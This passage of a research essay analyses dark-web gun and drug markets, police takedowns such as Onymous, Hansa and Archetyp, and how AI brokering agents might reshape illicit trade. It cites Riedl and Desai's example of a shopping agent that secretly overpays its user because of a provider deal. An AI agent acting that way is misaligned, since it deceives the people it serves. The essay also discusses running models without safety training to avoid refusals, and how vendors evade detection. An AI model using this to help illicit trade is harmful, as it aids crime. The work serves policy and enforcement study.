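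Criminal cases show that some cryptomarket gun sales are real. Four men in the US state of Georgia pleaded guilty to smuggling guns that their group had sold through Black Market Reloaded, an early cryptomarket. Broadhurst and colleagues report that the group sent more than 70 firearms to over a dozen countries. *An assessment of the state of firearm sales on the Dark Web*, a study of prices for 287 firearm products from 20 vendors, also notes multiple arrests of people buying guns on these sites.

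Nobody knows how many of the other listings are genuine. VICE's *The Dark Web Gun Trade May Be Bigger Than You Think* describes markets that seem full of con artists and police posing as gun dealers. RAND Europe could not tell either group from real vendors, so its counts probably include both. UNODA mentions a vendor who cheated a German journalist trying to buy a Kalashnikov for $800 in Bitcoin.

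Broadhurst and colleagues suspected that one of their markets was a scam or a honeypot, a site set up to catch buyers, because its products and prices never changed. They also found little change in listings or prices at the 12 single-vendor shops, but they took this as a sign of persistence and called the shops a "credible and persistent alternative" to the larger markets. The listings could equally have stayed the same because the shops had nothing to sell and so never ran out of stock.

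Prices are weak evidence in the same direction. The Georgia group charged $3,400 for a Glock pistol that usually sells for $500. In RAND Europe's data, the average asking price for a Glock on its own was $1,189, above American retail prices but about a third of what the Georgia group charged. A scammer can ask whatever price attracts buyers, but someone who really mails guns abroad needs to earn enough to justify the risk of prison. Still, the comparison uses one group's prices from a different market, and other vendors may have lower costs or face more competition.

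### Why guns did not follow drugs

Bans by market operators cannot explain why guns sold so poorly where they were allowed, though bans may have reduced sales on particular sites. Operators have reason to ban guns, which attract police attention, but 15 of the 18 markets whose rules RAND Europe checked in 2016 either allowed arms sales or did not prohibit them, and nine had a section for firearms. In 2019 some markets removed weapons, while two with apparent bans left the listings up. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues also mention a weapons market linked to Silk Road that opened in 2012 and closed within months because it attracted little trade.

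Fraud is a better explanation. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues argue that buyers distrust gun vendors who have little feedback, and distrusted vendors have trouble getting any. Drug vendors also started with no reviews, but they may have overcome this partly because a drug buyer can test a vendor with a small order and return the next month. The average gun sale in RAND Europe's data was worth about $1,300, and many buyers presumably want only one gun. If so, gun vendors accumulate reviews slowly and have less to gain from satisfying a customer who will probably not return.

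An agent could not do much about this, because most gun listings have no reviews for it to read.

Delivery is a third obstacle because, as Rhumorbarbe and colleagues point out, a gun is harder to hide in the post than a small quantity of drugs. RAND Europe's sales figures partly fit this explanation. Pistols had an estimated 52 monthly sales from 284 listings, compared with three from 33 listings for rifles and one from 22 for submachine guns. The rifle and submachine gun sales are too few to support a firm conclusion, and buyers may simply prefer pistols.

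Ammunition, like guns, is hard to send legally in many countries, yet 59 per cent of ammunition listings had feedback, against about 14 per cent of firearm listings. Ammunition costs much less than a gun, so a buyer who is scammed loses less, and people who use it need to replace it. This suggests that fraud and infrequent buying hold back gun sales, as well as the difficulty of posting guns.

Supply and legal alternatives matter too. Copeland, Wallin and Holt concluded that most of the guns they saw had probably come from the legal trade, according to a summary by Broadhurst and colleagues. A vendor therefore has to divert each gun from a legal owner or dealer, or find one already on the black market, whereas drug producers can make more when demand rises. Many Americans can buy a gun in a shop, so they have little reason to buy one from a stranger online. Demand should be stronger where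 gun laws are strict, but parcels sent there have to get past customs.

Only 4 per cent of RAND Europe's weapons listings offered to ship solely within the vendor's own country. Most vendors said they would ship worldwide, but the data do not show buyers' locations or where the guns went. Drug buyers can often avoid shipping across a border by choosing a domestic vendor, but a gun buyer in a country with strict laws may not have one to choose.

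After the fall of the Qaddafi regime, people in Libya advertised weapons on social media, especially Facebook. Broadhurst and colleagues cite research that recorded 1,346 such offers between November 2014 and November 2015, or about 112 a month. These were advertisements, so they should be compared with cryptomarket listings, not with RAND Europe's estimated sales. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues nonetheless judge that the social media trade was much larger than the cryptomarket trade. Facebook made it easy to find a seller, as cryptomarkets did, but Libya also had plenty of weapons, and a seller could be close enough to hand one over in person. Weak policing surely helped too. Easy search seems to have led to more trade where supply and delivery were also easier.

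Digital weapon products are the opposite case, because delivery is no obstacle. RAND Europe found 222 listings for them, mostly manuals, with a few files for 3D printing. They had about 41 sales a month, not far short of firearms, but these brought in only $212 in total. Such guides had circulated on the web well before cryptomarkets existed, so buyers had little reason to pay much for them. Their low price doesn't indicate how dangerous they are, but it does show that a digital product can gain little commercially from easier search if people could already find it.

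No study properly separates these obstacles. Doing so would require, for example, comparing vendors who sold the same gun with and without having to mail it. But finding a listing was clearly not the main difficulty, since a buyer in 2016 could look through hundreds of guns within minutes, and very few of those listings led to a visible sale.

### Packing, posting and receiving

Drug vendors still need people to handle the goods, even when everything else happens online. Joyce and Jofre found people who packed drugs in 61 of their 80 court files and people who mailed parcels in 43. Most vendors worked from private homes. Vendors had operated for an average of 19 months before arrest. Dividing the average of 6,306 sales by 19 months gives more than 300 parcels a month, though the two averages come from different sets of files.

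Vendors often exposed themselves while handling parcels. In the 72 cases where the files explained how police first identified a vendor, the most common errors occurred while dropping off parcels (20 cases) or packing them (12), which together account for 44 per cent. The investigations then took nine months on average.

Joyce and Jofre argue that the offline side gives vendors opportunities as well as weaknesses, since the post carries so much other mail and a home is hard to watch. Their sample contains only vendors who were caught, so it cannot show how many others posted parcels for years without trouble. Interviews could help fill this gap, but there have been few. Munksgaard, Coomber and colleagues (2020), in *Selling drugs on darkweb cryptomarkets*, describe a "dearth of knowledge" about why people sell drugs on these sites.

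A busy vendor can face a high risk even when the risk per parcel is low. If, for illustration, one parcel in 10,000 gives police a useful lead, a vendor who sends 100 parcels has about a 1 per cent chance of giving police at least one lead. After 6,306 parcels, the chance is about 47 per cent. If agents brought a vendor ten times as many orders, the vendor would have to pack and post ten times as many parcels, which would increase this risk. Sellers of stolen data or software avoid it because they have nothing to post.

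Buyers are exposed too, because someone has to receive the parcel. In Joyce and Jofre's news reports, two men in Cyprus were caught collecting one that contained 10 kilograms of cannabis. UNODA lists surveillance and controlled deliveries, in which police let a parcel continue under observation, among the methods that work where the online and offline parts of a trade meet. It also warns that these methods are expensive and that an arrested buyer may not know who the vendor is. The need for delivery therefore constrains illicit trade, but police can't rely on it to stop the trade.

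An agent could take over some of the office work involved in sending parcels. In one American case, members of a group used a chat to divide up the order list, the labels and the stock. Software could keep the order list, but a person would still have to handle the drugs. An agent might hire someone to do that. That person would then bear the risk and could become a witness against whoever gave the instructions.

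### Which goods agents should change most

These studies suggest that brokering agents would change illicit trade most where the product is digital and the main obstacle is finding a reliable seller, and least where the main obstacle is supply or delivery. None of the studies observed agents, so the predictions in the table below are inferred from how people traded without them.

| Type of good | Main obstacles | Expected effect of agents |
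|---|---|---|
| Malware, stolen data and other digital goods | Finding and vetting a competent seller | Large |
| Manuals and files that already circulate widely | Few | Small |
| Drugs in personal amounts | Delivery, and search for buyers outside cryptomarkets | Modest |
| Firearms sent by post | Supply, fraud and delivery | Very small |

Crypters, which disguise malware and are sold on the Exploit forum, are a good example of the first group. The seller can deliver one as a file, and the hard part is finding an honest seller. An agent that could compare samples from several sellers would make that much easier. The direction of the effect is less certain than its size, because if an AI model can write crypters, buyers may not need sellers, and the trade could shrink even as the crime it supports becomes easier.

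Regular cryptomarket customers would gain little from using AI agents to buy drugs. People who rely on a few local contacts could gain much more, as buyers did when cryptomarkets first appeared, but the number of vendors willing to pack and post the extra orders would limit that gain.

The prediction for guns is the most likely to need revising, because it assumes that guns are sent by post. An agent that matched buyers and sellers in the same city would avoid the difficulty of posting guns, and the Libyan case suggests that local matching can support a much larger trade where guns are plentiful. But buyers and sellers would again face the dangers of meeting a stranger, including robbery and police stings. Even a small increase in sales could do serious harm. VICE reports that weapons used in the 2016 Munich attack, in which a gunman killed nine people, came from the dark web.

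The prediction would be wrong if agents became common and confirmed sales of guns sent by post rose as fast as sales of digital goods, with no change in supply or postal checks. That would mean search mattered more for guns than these studies suggest. A rise in listings would not be enough to show this, since an agent can produce many advertisements for guns that do not exist.

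## What happened after police takedowns

Search matters most just after a familiar seller disappears. When police close a cryptomarket, its buyers and vendors must find each other again elsewhere, and each buyer must work out whether a new account belongs to the old vendor. A brokering agent could help with both tasks. Past recovery times, and the reasons for delays, therefore give some idea of how much agents could speed up a recovery.

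Police operations are natural experiments because they affect some traders and not others, without researchers arranging it. The unaffected traders show roughly what would have happened without the operation. This comparison is rarely clean on cryptomarkets, because everyone reads the same news and vendors can move from a closed market to an open one. Criminologists call this movement displacement, whether the trade goes to other markets, channels or places.

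### Closing several markets at once

In November 2014 police from the United States and 16 European countries arrested 17 people and closed many sites in Operation Onymous. The sites included Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra, an earlier market with the same name as the large Russian one. Police also closed the markets' forums. According to *Operation Onymous*, an analysis on Swansea University's website, the police had learned from the first Silk Road, whose members used its surviving forum to build a replacement. Agora and Evolution, two of the largest markets, stayed open.

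In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) followed these five markets from January 2014 to March 2015, using copies of 226,297 different listings by 7,280 vendors. Feedback was again used as a proxy for sales. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had not targeted. They then rebounded, and within about two months of the operation they appeared to be twice as high as before, although they were now spread across two markets instead of five.

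Vendor numbers took longer to recover. The count of active vendors stopped falling in December and had almost returned to its October peak when the data ended in March. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni say in their discussion that this recovery took one month, but the weekly counts they describe fit a longer recovery. Prices did not rise, although the vendors who stayed faced less competition and perhaps more risk. Some vendors may have kept their prices the same but sent smaller amounts or weaker drugs.

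Décary-Hétu and Giommoni measured displacement by checking which of the vendors active in the five weeks before the operation were still selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards.

| Where the vendor sold before Onymous | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on Agora or Evolution | 75% | 80% | 81% |
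| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

About a fifth of the vendors whose markets stayed open were also inactive after 12 weeks. Ordinary turnover may explain some of that, but it can't explain the loss of 92 per cent of the vendors whose markets had closed. Most vendors who already had an account on another market kept selling, though they may have been more committed to begin with.

The 92 per cent did not all quit. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni matched vendors by the spelling of their names, so a vendor who chose a completely new name would look like one who had left. Others may have moved to smaller markets or gone back to selling offline. But fewer new vendors joined Agora and Evolution in the weeks after the operation, and the number did not rise again until January. A large, immediate wave of renamed vendors is therefore unlikely, though some could have waited before returning under new names.

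The comparison has other weaknesses. Agora and Evolution reacted to the operation, so they don't show what an undisturbed market would have done. The software copied the markets anywhere from zero to four times a week, and a vendor whose page it missed can look like one who left. For this reason, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on trends instead of formal tests. Their data also cover only one November and December, so an ordinary pre-Christmas dip could account for part of the fall.

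One of their conclusions does not follow from their data. They argue that buyers turned to fewer, more trusted vendors, and their evidence is that the average vendor's share of sales stopped falling. But a market's average share is one divided by its number of active vendors, so with 1,000 vendors it is 0.1 per cent however buyers spread their orders. It stops falling whenever vendor numbers stop growing.

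A wider count of vendor names, covering 39 cryptomarkets from October 2013 to November 2015, fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after Evolution closed in March 2015. Neither event significantly changed the rate at which vendor numbers grew. These estimates compare vendor numbers with the earlier trend extended forward, so the estimated effect includes the impact of anything else that happened in the same month. If growth did continue at the old rate after each drop, vendor numbers would return to their earlier level but stay below where they would otherwise have been.

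Evolution closed because of an exit scam, not police action. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) reports that the site shut suddenly, the money in escrow vanished, and Agora then became the largest market. This scam at one market removed more vendor names than an international police operation against several. Much of the drop after a police closure may come from vendors losing a place to trade, which happens whoever closes the market. The comparison does not prove that fraud frightens vendors more than arrest does, because Evolution was very large by then.

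Repeated closures may also have kept Western markets smaller than they would have been, a slower benefit that studies of the weeks around a closure may miss. *Hydra*, a study of the Russian market, notes that Russian police arrested couriers and other minor participants but apparently did not try to close the site. The site lasted much longer than its Western counterparts and grew far larger, reportedly handling most of Russia's retail drug trade. Russia is only one country, with its own drug trade and delivery methods, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

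### Taking a reputation to the next market

A vendor who moves to a new market can bring some proof of identity. Many vendors use PGP, an encryption program that gives each user a public key and a matching secret key. The vendor signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A buyer who has the vendor's public key from a closed market can confirm that whoever controls the new account also controls the old vendor's secret key.

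When police seized the first Silk Road in 2013, six other markets were already active, and many of its vendors had accounts on them. According to *Online Black-Markets*, a study of how such markets hold together, buyers recognised vendors by their cryptographic keys, and the vendors' reputations survived the seizure.

A key proves a vendor's identity on a new site but does not transfer their old ratings. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) uses keys to follow vendors from Evolution to Agora, where they had to start again without their ratings. It treats them as good sellers whom buyers could no longer tell apart from newcomers. It estimates that being recognisable as a good seller was worth about $1,650 a week in extra revenue, and concludes that reputation is at least partly non-transferable between sites. The estimate covers only vendors who chose to carry on, and they may have had more to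 gain from doing so than those who gave up.

Later markets made it easier for users to move from earlier ones. In an article for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, Fares describes how Archetyp, the European drug market that police closed in June 2025, encouraged new arrivals to post signed messages linking them to their accounts on earlier markets. Archetyp had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings. German police led the operation against it, in which authorities arrested eight people, seized servers in the Netherlands and froze €7.8 million.

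Within hours of the Archetyp takedown, vendors were proving their identities on forums and telling buyers where to find them. Within two days, scammers had opened a fake "Archetyp V2" and were impersonating well-known vendors. Abacus, one of the markets that took in Archetyp's users, was overwhelmed by the influx. It vanished within weeks, in what many users believed was an exit scam. A closure can evidently do further damage at the next market, because the sudden inflow of money gives the operator more to steal.

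Fares's evidence comes from public posts, with no count of sales or vendors and no comparison group. A vendor who announced a new account within hours may not have recovered any customers. But the posts show that vendors could contact their buyers again very quickly, and that impostors were nearly as quick.

Fares concludes that police should target the tools used to recover from takedowns, such as forums, identity proofs and shared market software, instead of one site after another. This is sensible in principle, but Operation Onymous included forums, and vendors still had a forum to use in 2025.

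### Running Hansa before closing it

In 2017 American and Dutch police tried to exploit displacement in a joint action called Operation Bayonet. Dutch police had traced the servers of a market called Hansa, arrested its administrators in Germany and secretly taken over the site. In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, without announcing it. Many of AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa, where police had switched off the encryption of private messages and could read details such as delivery addresses. After running Hansa for 27 days, the Dutch police closed it and announced what they had done. The FBI admitted its part the same day.

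van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined what vendors did next by looking at Dream Market, which became the largest market. It had been gaining about 20 users a day. From July it gained more than 60 a day, and 180 on some days. Among them were 220 new vendors who registered in July and August. van Wegberg and Verburgh looked up each one in a search engine that recorded vendors' names and PGP keys across markets.

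About half of the 220 vendors had sold only on AlphaBay, 8 per cent on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2 per cent only on Hansa. (The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40 per cent, but its chart and its count of 131 vendors with a known past both fit 50.) The remaining 40 per cent had no visible history. Of the 131, two-thirds kept both their name and their key, 20 per cent changed only the key, 8 per cent changed only the name, and 6 per cent changed both but left another trace, such as a reused email address.

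AlphaBay's vendors arrived quickly after it closed, and their number levelled off in late July. Around the day police revealed that they had been running Hansa, vendors without a history began to make up more of the arrivals. van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that many were old vendors who had given up their names, keys and ratings because they feared that police could connect them to an arrest file.

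That inference is reasonable but rests on a weak comparison. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer vendors would likely arrive from it anyway. The FBI's admission came on the same day as the Dutch announcement, so it is hard to separate the effect of distrust of Hansa from that of the news about AlphaBay. Some of the vendors without a history must have been real beginners, but the paper does not give the share of such vendors among Dream Market's arrivals in an ordinary month, so it is not possible to tell how many. The 220 also exclude vendors who already had accounts on Dream Market.

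van Wegberg and Verburgh also contrast Hansa with "simple" takedowns, after which, they argue, vendors just move and carry on. One of the studies they cite for this is Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's, in which only 6 to 8 per cent of vendors from the closed markets resurfaced under recognisable names. The percentages measure different things, since one is a share of the old vendors and the other a share of the new arrivals. Still, vendors seem to have been dropping out of sight well before Hansa, and the Dutch operation may have been less of a departure than it looked.

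Bayonet may also have changed the value of a good record. Chua estimates that the revenue gap between five-star and four-star vendors grew by 32.5 percentage points. Frightened buyers may have gone to the vendors with the best records, but the gap could also have widened because the mix of remaining vendors had changed.

### Arresting a vendor and leaving the market open

Arresting a seller leaves the site running, so researchers can see who keeps trading there. In May 2014 American police arrested the leader of a group that allegedly sold counterfeit Xanax and other drugs on Silk Road 2 under the name Xanax King. Investigators then used the group's account to deliver orders to its customers, which led to nearly 60 further arrests. The news became public in early June. The group had made about 60 sales a week, or 0.3 per cent of the market's total, so removing it could have little direct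 effect on total sales.

In *Shedding Light on the Dark*, Chan, He and colleagues compared Silk Road 2 with Agora and Evolution, which had no known arrests or closures during the study period, April to October 2014. Their difference-in-differences method takes the change on the market where the arrest happened and subtracts the change on the others over the same period. To minimize the arrest's effect on the comparison group, they included only Agora and Evolution vendors who were based outside the United States and did not share a name with a Silk Road 2 vendor.

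After the news, the average vendor on Silk Road 2 made 39 per cent fewer sales and the number of vendors fell by 56 per cent, according to INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web* (2023), a summary by the journal's publisher. Total sales would have fallen by more than 39 per cent because there were fewer vendors. An earlier draft of the paper put the fall in total sales at 76.6 per cent for American vendors. Small vendors reacted most, perhaps because they had less income and reputation to lose by leaving. *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2023), the published version, adds that vendors of more dangerous drugs reacted more strongly.

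These are relative changes. If the average vendor went from 100 sales to 80 on Silk Road 2 and from 100 to 130 elsewhere, the method would give a fall of about 38 per cent, although sales on Silk Road 2 had fallen by only 20 per cent. Something like this probably happened. The draft describes Silk Road 2 as the leading market in September 2014, with sales of at least $8 million a month. If its sales had dropped by 70 per cent or more, they would have been over $25 million a month in the spring, nearly four times the average of the original Silk Road. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, who studied the same markets, found that vendor numbers mostly rose until Onymous. Much of the estimated effect may therefore come from growth on Agora and Evolution that Silk Road 2 did not share.

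Two other results also raise doubts about whether the arrest caused the decline. The estimated effect kept growing for about 20 weeks, whereas one would expect the shock of a single arrest to fade. Vendors outside the United States also reduced their sales almost as much as Americans did. Chan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the FBI's reach frightened people abroad, but foreign vendors' sales would also have fallen if buyers were leaving Silk Road 2 for reasons unrelated to the arrest. Because only one market was exposed to the arrest, the data can hardly separate these explanations.

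Chan and colleagues tested several alternative explanations. Trends on the markets looked similar before the arrest, matching vendors with similar histories gave similar results, and there was no jump in new vendors on Agora or Evolution. They also found that few newcomers there used names from Silk Road 2. That last check is weaker than it seems, because a vendor frightened by an arrest has good reason to choose a different name. An effect still seems likely, but it would be unwise to plan on the figures of 39 and 56 per cent.

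Closing a market often helps police arrest its vendors, because a seized server contains evidence about both buyers and sellers. After German authorities seized DarkMarket in January 2021, the data helped police in several countries arrest 150 people, according to the DEA's *Department of Justice Announces Results of Operation Dark HunTor*. A Canadian investigation that also began with a German takedown led to seven arrests in a group that allegedly shipped about 400 packages a week, according to the Canadian Press' *Multiple suspects charged in dark web drug trafficking network* (2025). The RCMP (2025), Canada's federal police, also lists leads on vendors among the benefits of closing a market. Studies that count sales in the weeks after a closure leave out these later arrests.

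Traders describe the effect of crackdowns as mostly modest. *Like aspirin for arthritis* (Décary-Hétu, Faubert and colleagues, 2023) analysed forum posts written after two other crackdowns. Most users said they would move to other sites or change their methods, and a few said they had been deterred. People who had quit for good would presumably post less, so the forum may understate deterrence.

### Attack services that came back within a day

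Recovery after a takedown may be slower for drug vendors, who have stock to protect and parcels to send, than for services that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. For a few dollars a month, these DDoS-for-hire services flood a website or home internet connection of the customer's choice with so much traffic that it stops working. They are the closest available example of how a takedown affects trade in a digital product.

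In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of these services, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that 25 of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The operators had also become quicker at getting new sites working. For the nine services seized twice, the median time from registering a new address to having a working site was one hour.

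Most visitors did not follow the services to their new addresses, which drew 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the old ones, although most of the names were nearly identical. The number of attacks recovered anyway. At one network of decoy machines that records attacks, the weekly count fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 after the first wave of takedowns, then returned to its earlier level in about six weeks. Three other sets of data, including the services' own published counts, also show a temporary fall. The second wave had no clear effect in any of them.

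Vu and colleagues compared the attack counts with what earlier trends and seasons would predict. It is hard to attribute the fall in attacks to the police because attacks sometimes fall around Christmas without any police action, and two of the four data sets show a significant fall the year before. But the kind of attack that these services typically sell fell significantly, while another kind did not, so the operation probably did reduce attacks, for six weeks at most.

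The damage to the seized services lasted, but attacks recovered quickly, so customers of those services seem to have found another one or another way to attack. The two largest services, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves but did not absorb the lost trade. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small newcomers. A new seller can apparently replace an old one within weeks in a business that requires little reputation and no shipping.

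Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake attack services before the first wave, let visitors register and then showed them a warning. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest mostly faded after a week. Forum users began to warn each other about police traps, and the belief that such services are legal has become less common than it was five years earlier. Vu and colleagues consider this a real change in attitude but can't say how much of it came from the fake sites.

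Some of the customers were programs, because smaller services resell the capacity of larger ones through automated requests. Ten suppliers received 97 per cent of the requests that Vu and colleagues recorded at seized addresses. Automation does not by itself make a trader adaptable. One customer's software, probably a reseller's, kept ordering attacks from a seized service for months because nobody had updated the software or checked whether the attacks were happening.

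### What police could seize from agents

If AI agents brokered illicit trade, police could choose among different targets, none of them exactly like a cryptomarket. The table compares these targets with past operations. Its last column is inference, because nobody has yet studied a takedown of trade between agents.

| Target | Closest precedent | What traders might keep |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace where agents meet | Onymous, Archetyp, Hansa | Keys, contacts and the agents' own records of past deals |
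| A registry of identities and ratings | Evolution's closure, which erased vendors' ratings | Everything, if the registry is on a public blockchain |
| A payment service | PayPal's closure of attack services' accounts in 2017 | Other ways to pay, probably less convenient |
| An account with an AI company | The attack services' dependence on a few suppliers | The agent's files and instructions, if stored elsewhere |

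The marketplace, the most familiar target for police, may become the least important, because an agent that can search many sites and message vendors directly has less need for a central listings page. If the marketplace also held the escrow, traders would still lose that money when it closed. A blockchain escrow contract, such as the one in the ERC-8183 draft, would prevent that loss.

A public registry of ratings could change the effect of takedowns more. Vendors who moved from Evolution to Agora lost income because their ratings didn't move with them, a loss that came with any closure. Under a standard such as ERC-8004, ratings would be stored on a blockchain, which police can't shut down by seizing one company's server. Police could still close the websites that display the ratings, but this would matter little if agents read the blockchain directly. Vendors could then keep their ratings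 after a marketplace closed.

Payment services are a more promising target, because there tend to be few convenient ones and they tend to have legal businesses to protect. PayPal's action caused large drops in the attack services' revenue, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues review. The services then switched to cryptocurrency. Cryptomarkets have used cryptocurrency from the start, so similar action would achieve less against them. It would have more effect where AI agents pay through ordinary companies.

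A model account is the new item on the list. If an AI company closes the account that runs an agent, the agent stops working until someone connects it to another model. That could be a competitor's model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision. The switch might take a technically able person an hour and others much longer. The account's records may matter more than the interruption, because they could contain the principal's instructions and every message to a vendor, which would resemble what Dutch police collected at Hansa. A service that ran agents for thousands of customers would hold all their records in one place.

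### How fast agents could move, and whether distrust would last

Recovery after a takedown has depended on the service getting back online and on customers finding and trusting it. Getting back online is already fast, since the attack services did it in one hour, so agents could add little to that step.

Agents could help customers much more with finding suppliers that have moved. The relaunched attack services lost most of their visitors, apparently partly because people did not know the new addresses or would not use them. An agent could watch the places where vendors announce a move, check the signature on each announcement and reject impostors like those who appeared after Archetyp closed, but only if someone had set it up to detect that a supplier had gone. Customers could then return within days or hours instead of weeks.

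Moving quickly is also risky. AlphaBay's users went straight to Hansa, a market that police controlled, and Archetyp's went to one that soon disappeared with their money. Agents built on the same few models and given similar instructions might all pick the same replacement within minutes. A single police-run market could then catch far more principals than Hansa did. Police would need to have it ready before the closure, since there might be no time afterward.

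Rebuilding trust is the part of recovery that agents could speed up least, at least when vendors abandon their identities. An agent can immediately recognise a vendor who keeps the same key after a simple closure, but it has nothing to verify if the vendor drops the key because police may have connected it to a name. Even 50 honest new ratings would reassure a buyer far less than the 1,000 that such a vendor might have given up. Earning more ratings requires completing more orders, and each drug order requires delivering a parcel.

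If vendors react as they seem to have done after Hansa, police should therefore hurt agent-run trade for longer by secretly running a market than by closing it. But there is little evidence that the distrust lasts. Van Wegberg and Verburgh's data end within about two months of the Hansa announcement, and Dream Market was still gaining users. A British campaign of search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks are illegal kept attacks on British targets flat for the six months it ran, but the effect disappeared soon after. *Connected to the end*, a study of online criminal networks, finds that police interventions reduce market activity but have little effect on how closely members are connected.

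An arrest also deters only people who hear about it. The small vendors who seem to have left Silk Road 2 after one arrest were reading the news themselves. An agent will keep ordering after an arrest unless its principal hears the news and stops it, or it has been instructed to treat arrests as a warning. Many principals might never learn that a vendor their agent uses has been arrested, because they use an agent partly to avoid following such things.

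Distrust would affect an agent's choices more directly if it concerned the records the agent reads. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni suggested in 2017 that police disrupt reputation systems instead of closing sites, and *The effect of a police crackdown on online drug sales* (Blais, Décary-Hétu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the question of targeting vendors' reputations. A registry that survives every seizure would be of little use to an illicit buyer who suspected that police had written some of the ratings or were running some of the vendors. Police would need to keep that suspicion credible, though, and agents with their own records of successful deals could rely on those instead.

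## What economic theory predicts when identities are cheap

Takedowns make illicit trade harder for weeks or months, whereas brokering agents could make it permanently easier. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that using a market has costs beyond the price of the goods, and that these costs shape how people organise business. Besides search cost, these transaction costs include the work of negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them.

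### Cheaper search in a trade without courts

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could do much of this work at very low marginal cost. Agents would replace some human brokers and some of people's own effort. The larger effect may come from trades that nobody would have bothered with before. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once, carry on after repeated failures and keep bargaining for months, because it is limited mainly by computing power rather than patience.

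The argument concerns lawful markets, but parts of it fit cryptomarkets well. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first where people already use human agents or where a large platform matches strangers, as cryptomarkets do. They also list hiding one's identity as a reason to use an agent. Disney, for example, kept sellers from raising their prices by buying the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, and illicit buyers have stronger reasons to hide who they are.

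The comparison with lawful markets fails on enforcement. In a lawful market, courts, card companies and platforms deal with much of the risk that remains once a buyer has found a seller. In an illicit market, the buyer and seller bear that risk themselves. Suppose a deal would leave the two of them $60 better off before costs. Searching and haggling cost $30, the expected loss from fraud is $25, and together they would pay $20 to remove the risk of arrest. These costs total $75, so they don't trade. If an agent cuts the cost of searching and haggling to $5, the total falls to $50 and the deal goes ahead. But if the expected loss from fraud were $45, the deal would fail even if searching and haggling cost nothing. Guns sent by post seem to have been in roughly that position.

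The agent also creates problems of its own. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that principals have always had to monitor their agents, and that the law deters misconduct by human agents partly through penalties that software cannot suffer. They describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Someone using an agent to buy drugs could be cheated in the same way and would have nobody to complain to. Riedl and Desai also expect safety training to make agents refuse many harmful tasks. Running a model without that training takes hardware and technical skill, a further burden that lawful buyers do not face.

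Easier communication does not always improve a market. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where employers receive too many and find it harder to pick the right person when AI lets people write them with very little effort. A vendor who receives too many enquiries, any of which might come from the police, could reasonably decide to deal only with existing customers.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's fraud

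A bad reputation deters fraud only if it follows the person who earned it. On a cryptomarket it often does not, because a vendor can drop the pseudonym with the bad record and start again under a new one.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive when people can easily replace their identities. In each round of their model, players are paired at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up each pseudonym's past behavior, and newcomers replace some of the players every round.

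If nobody can change names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, so cheating leaves a player worse off. If players can change names freely, this no longer works, because a cheater can return in the next round under a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then one malicious player, or one honest mistake, would end cooperation for everyone.

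In the arrangement that survives, newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with occasional cheating from established players until they have a record. Anyone who cheats and changes names has to start over as a newcomer, so established players prefer to keep their names and good records. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. If a share α of players leaves each round, average earnings are about 1 − α/(2 − α) per round. When one player in ten leaves, that is 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

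The loss is small on average, but newcomers bear it at the start, even if they have done nothing wrong. The theory fits what researchers have seen. New sellers on the Exploit forum offer free or cheap work, and vendors who moved from Evolution to Agora lost income although they were probably no less honest than before.

The model still overstates how well reputation works, for two reasons. It assumes that the public record is accurate, so nobody can fake a history. It also assumes that players don't know when they will leave, whereas a vendor planning an exit scam chooses the date.

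Friedman and Resnick consider charging for each new name. A fee discourages players from starting over, but it also excludes poorer players, and a fee too high for them may still be too low to deter the richest. If players instead posted a bond that they forfeited for cheating, a central authority would have to decide who had cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, where an intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies a single pseudonym, using encryption so that it never learns which one. Lawful agentic commerce could adopt something like this. Illicit traders would be unwise to do so, because the intermediary would still have a list of who had signed up, which the police would want.

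### When a better record makes theft more tempting

Gatta and colleagues study the same problem for AI agents that sell services. Their model describes a seller by two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level, *F*, measures how good the seller's ratings are, and maturity, *M*, measures how much of a track record the ratings are based on. Together they determine demand, which is how much business customers give the seller. A seller with a perfect score from three customers gets little business, and so does one with a long record of bad work. In the numerical examples, demand is the square root of *F* × *M*.

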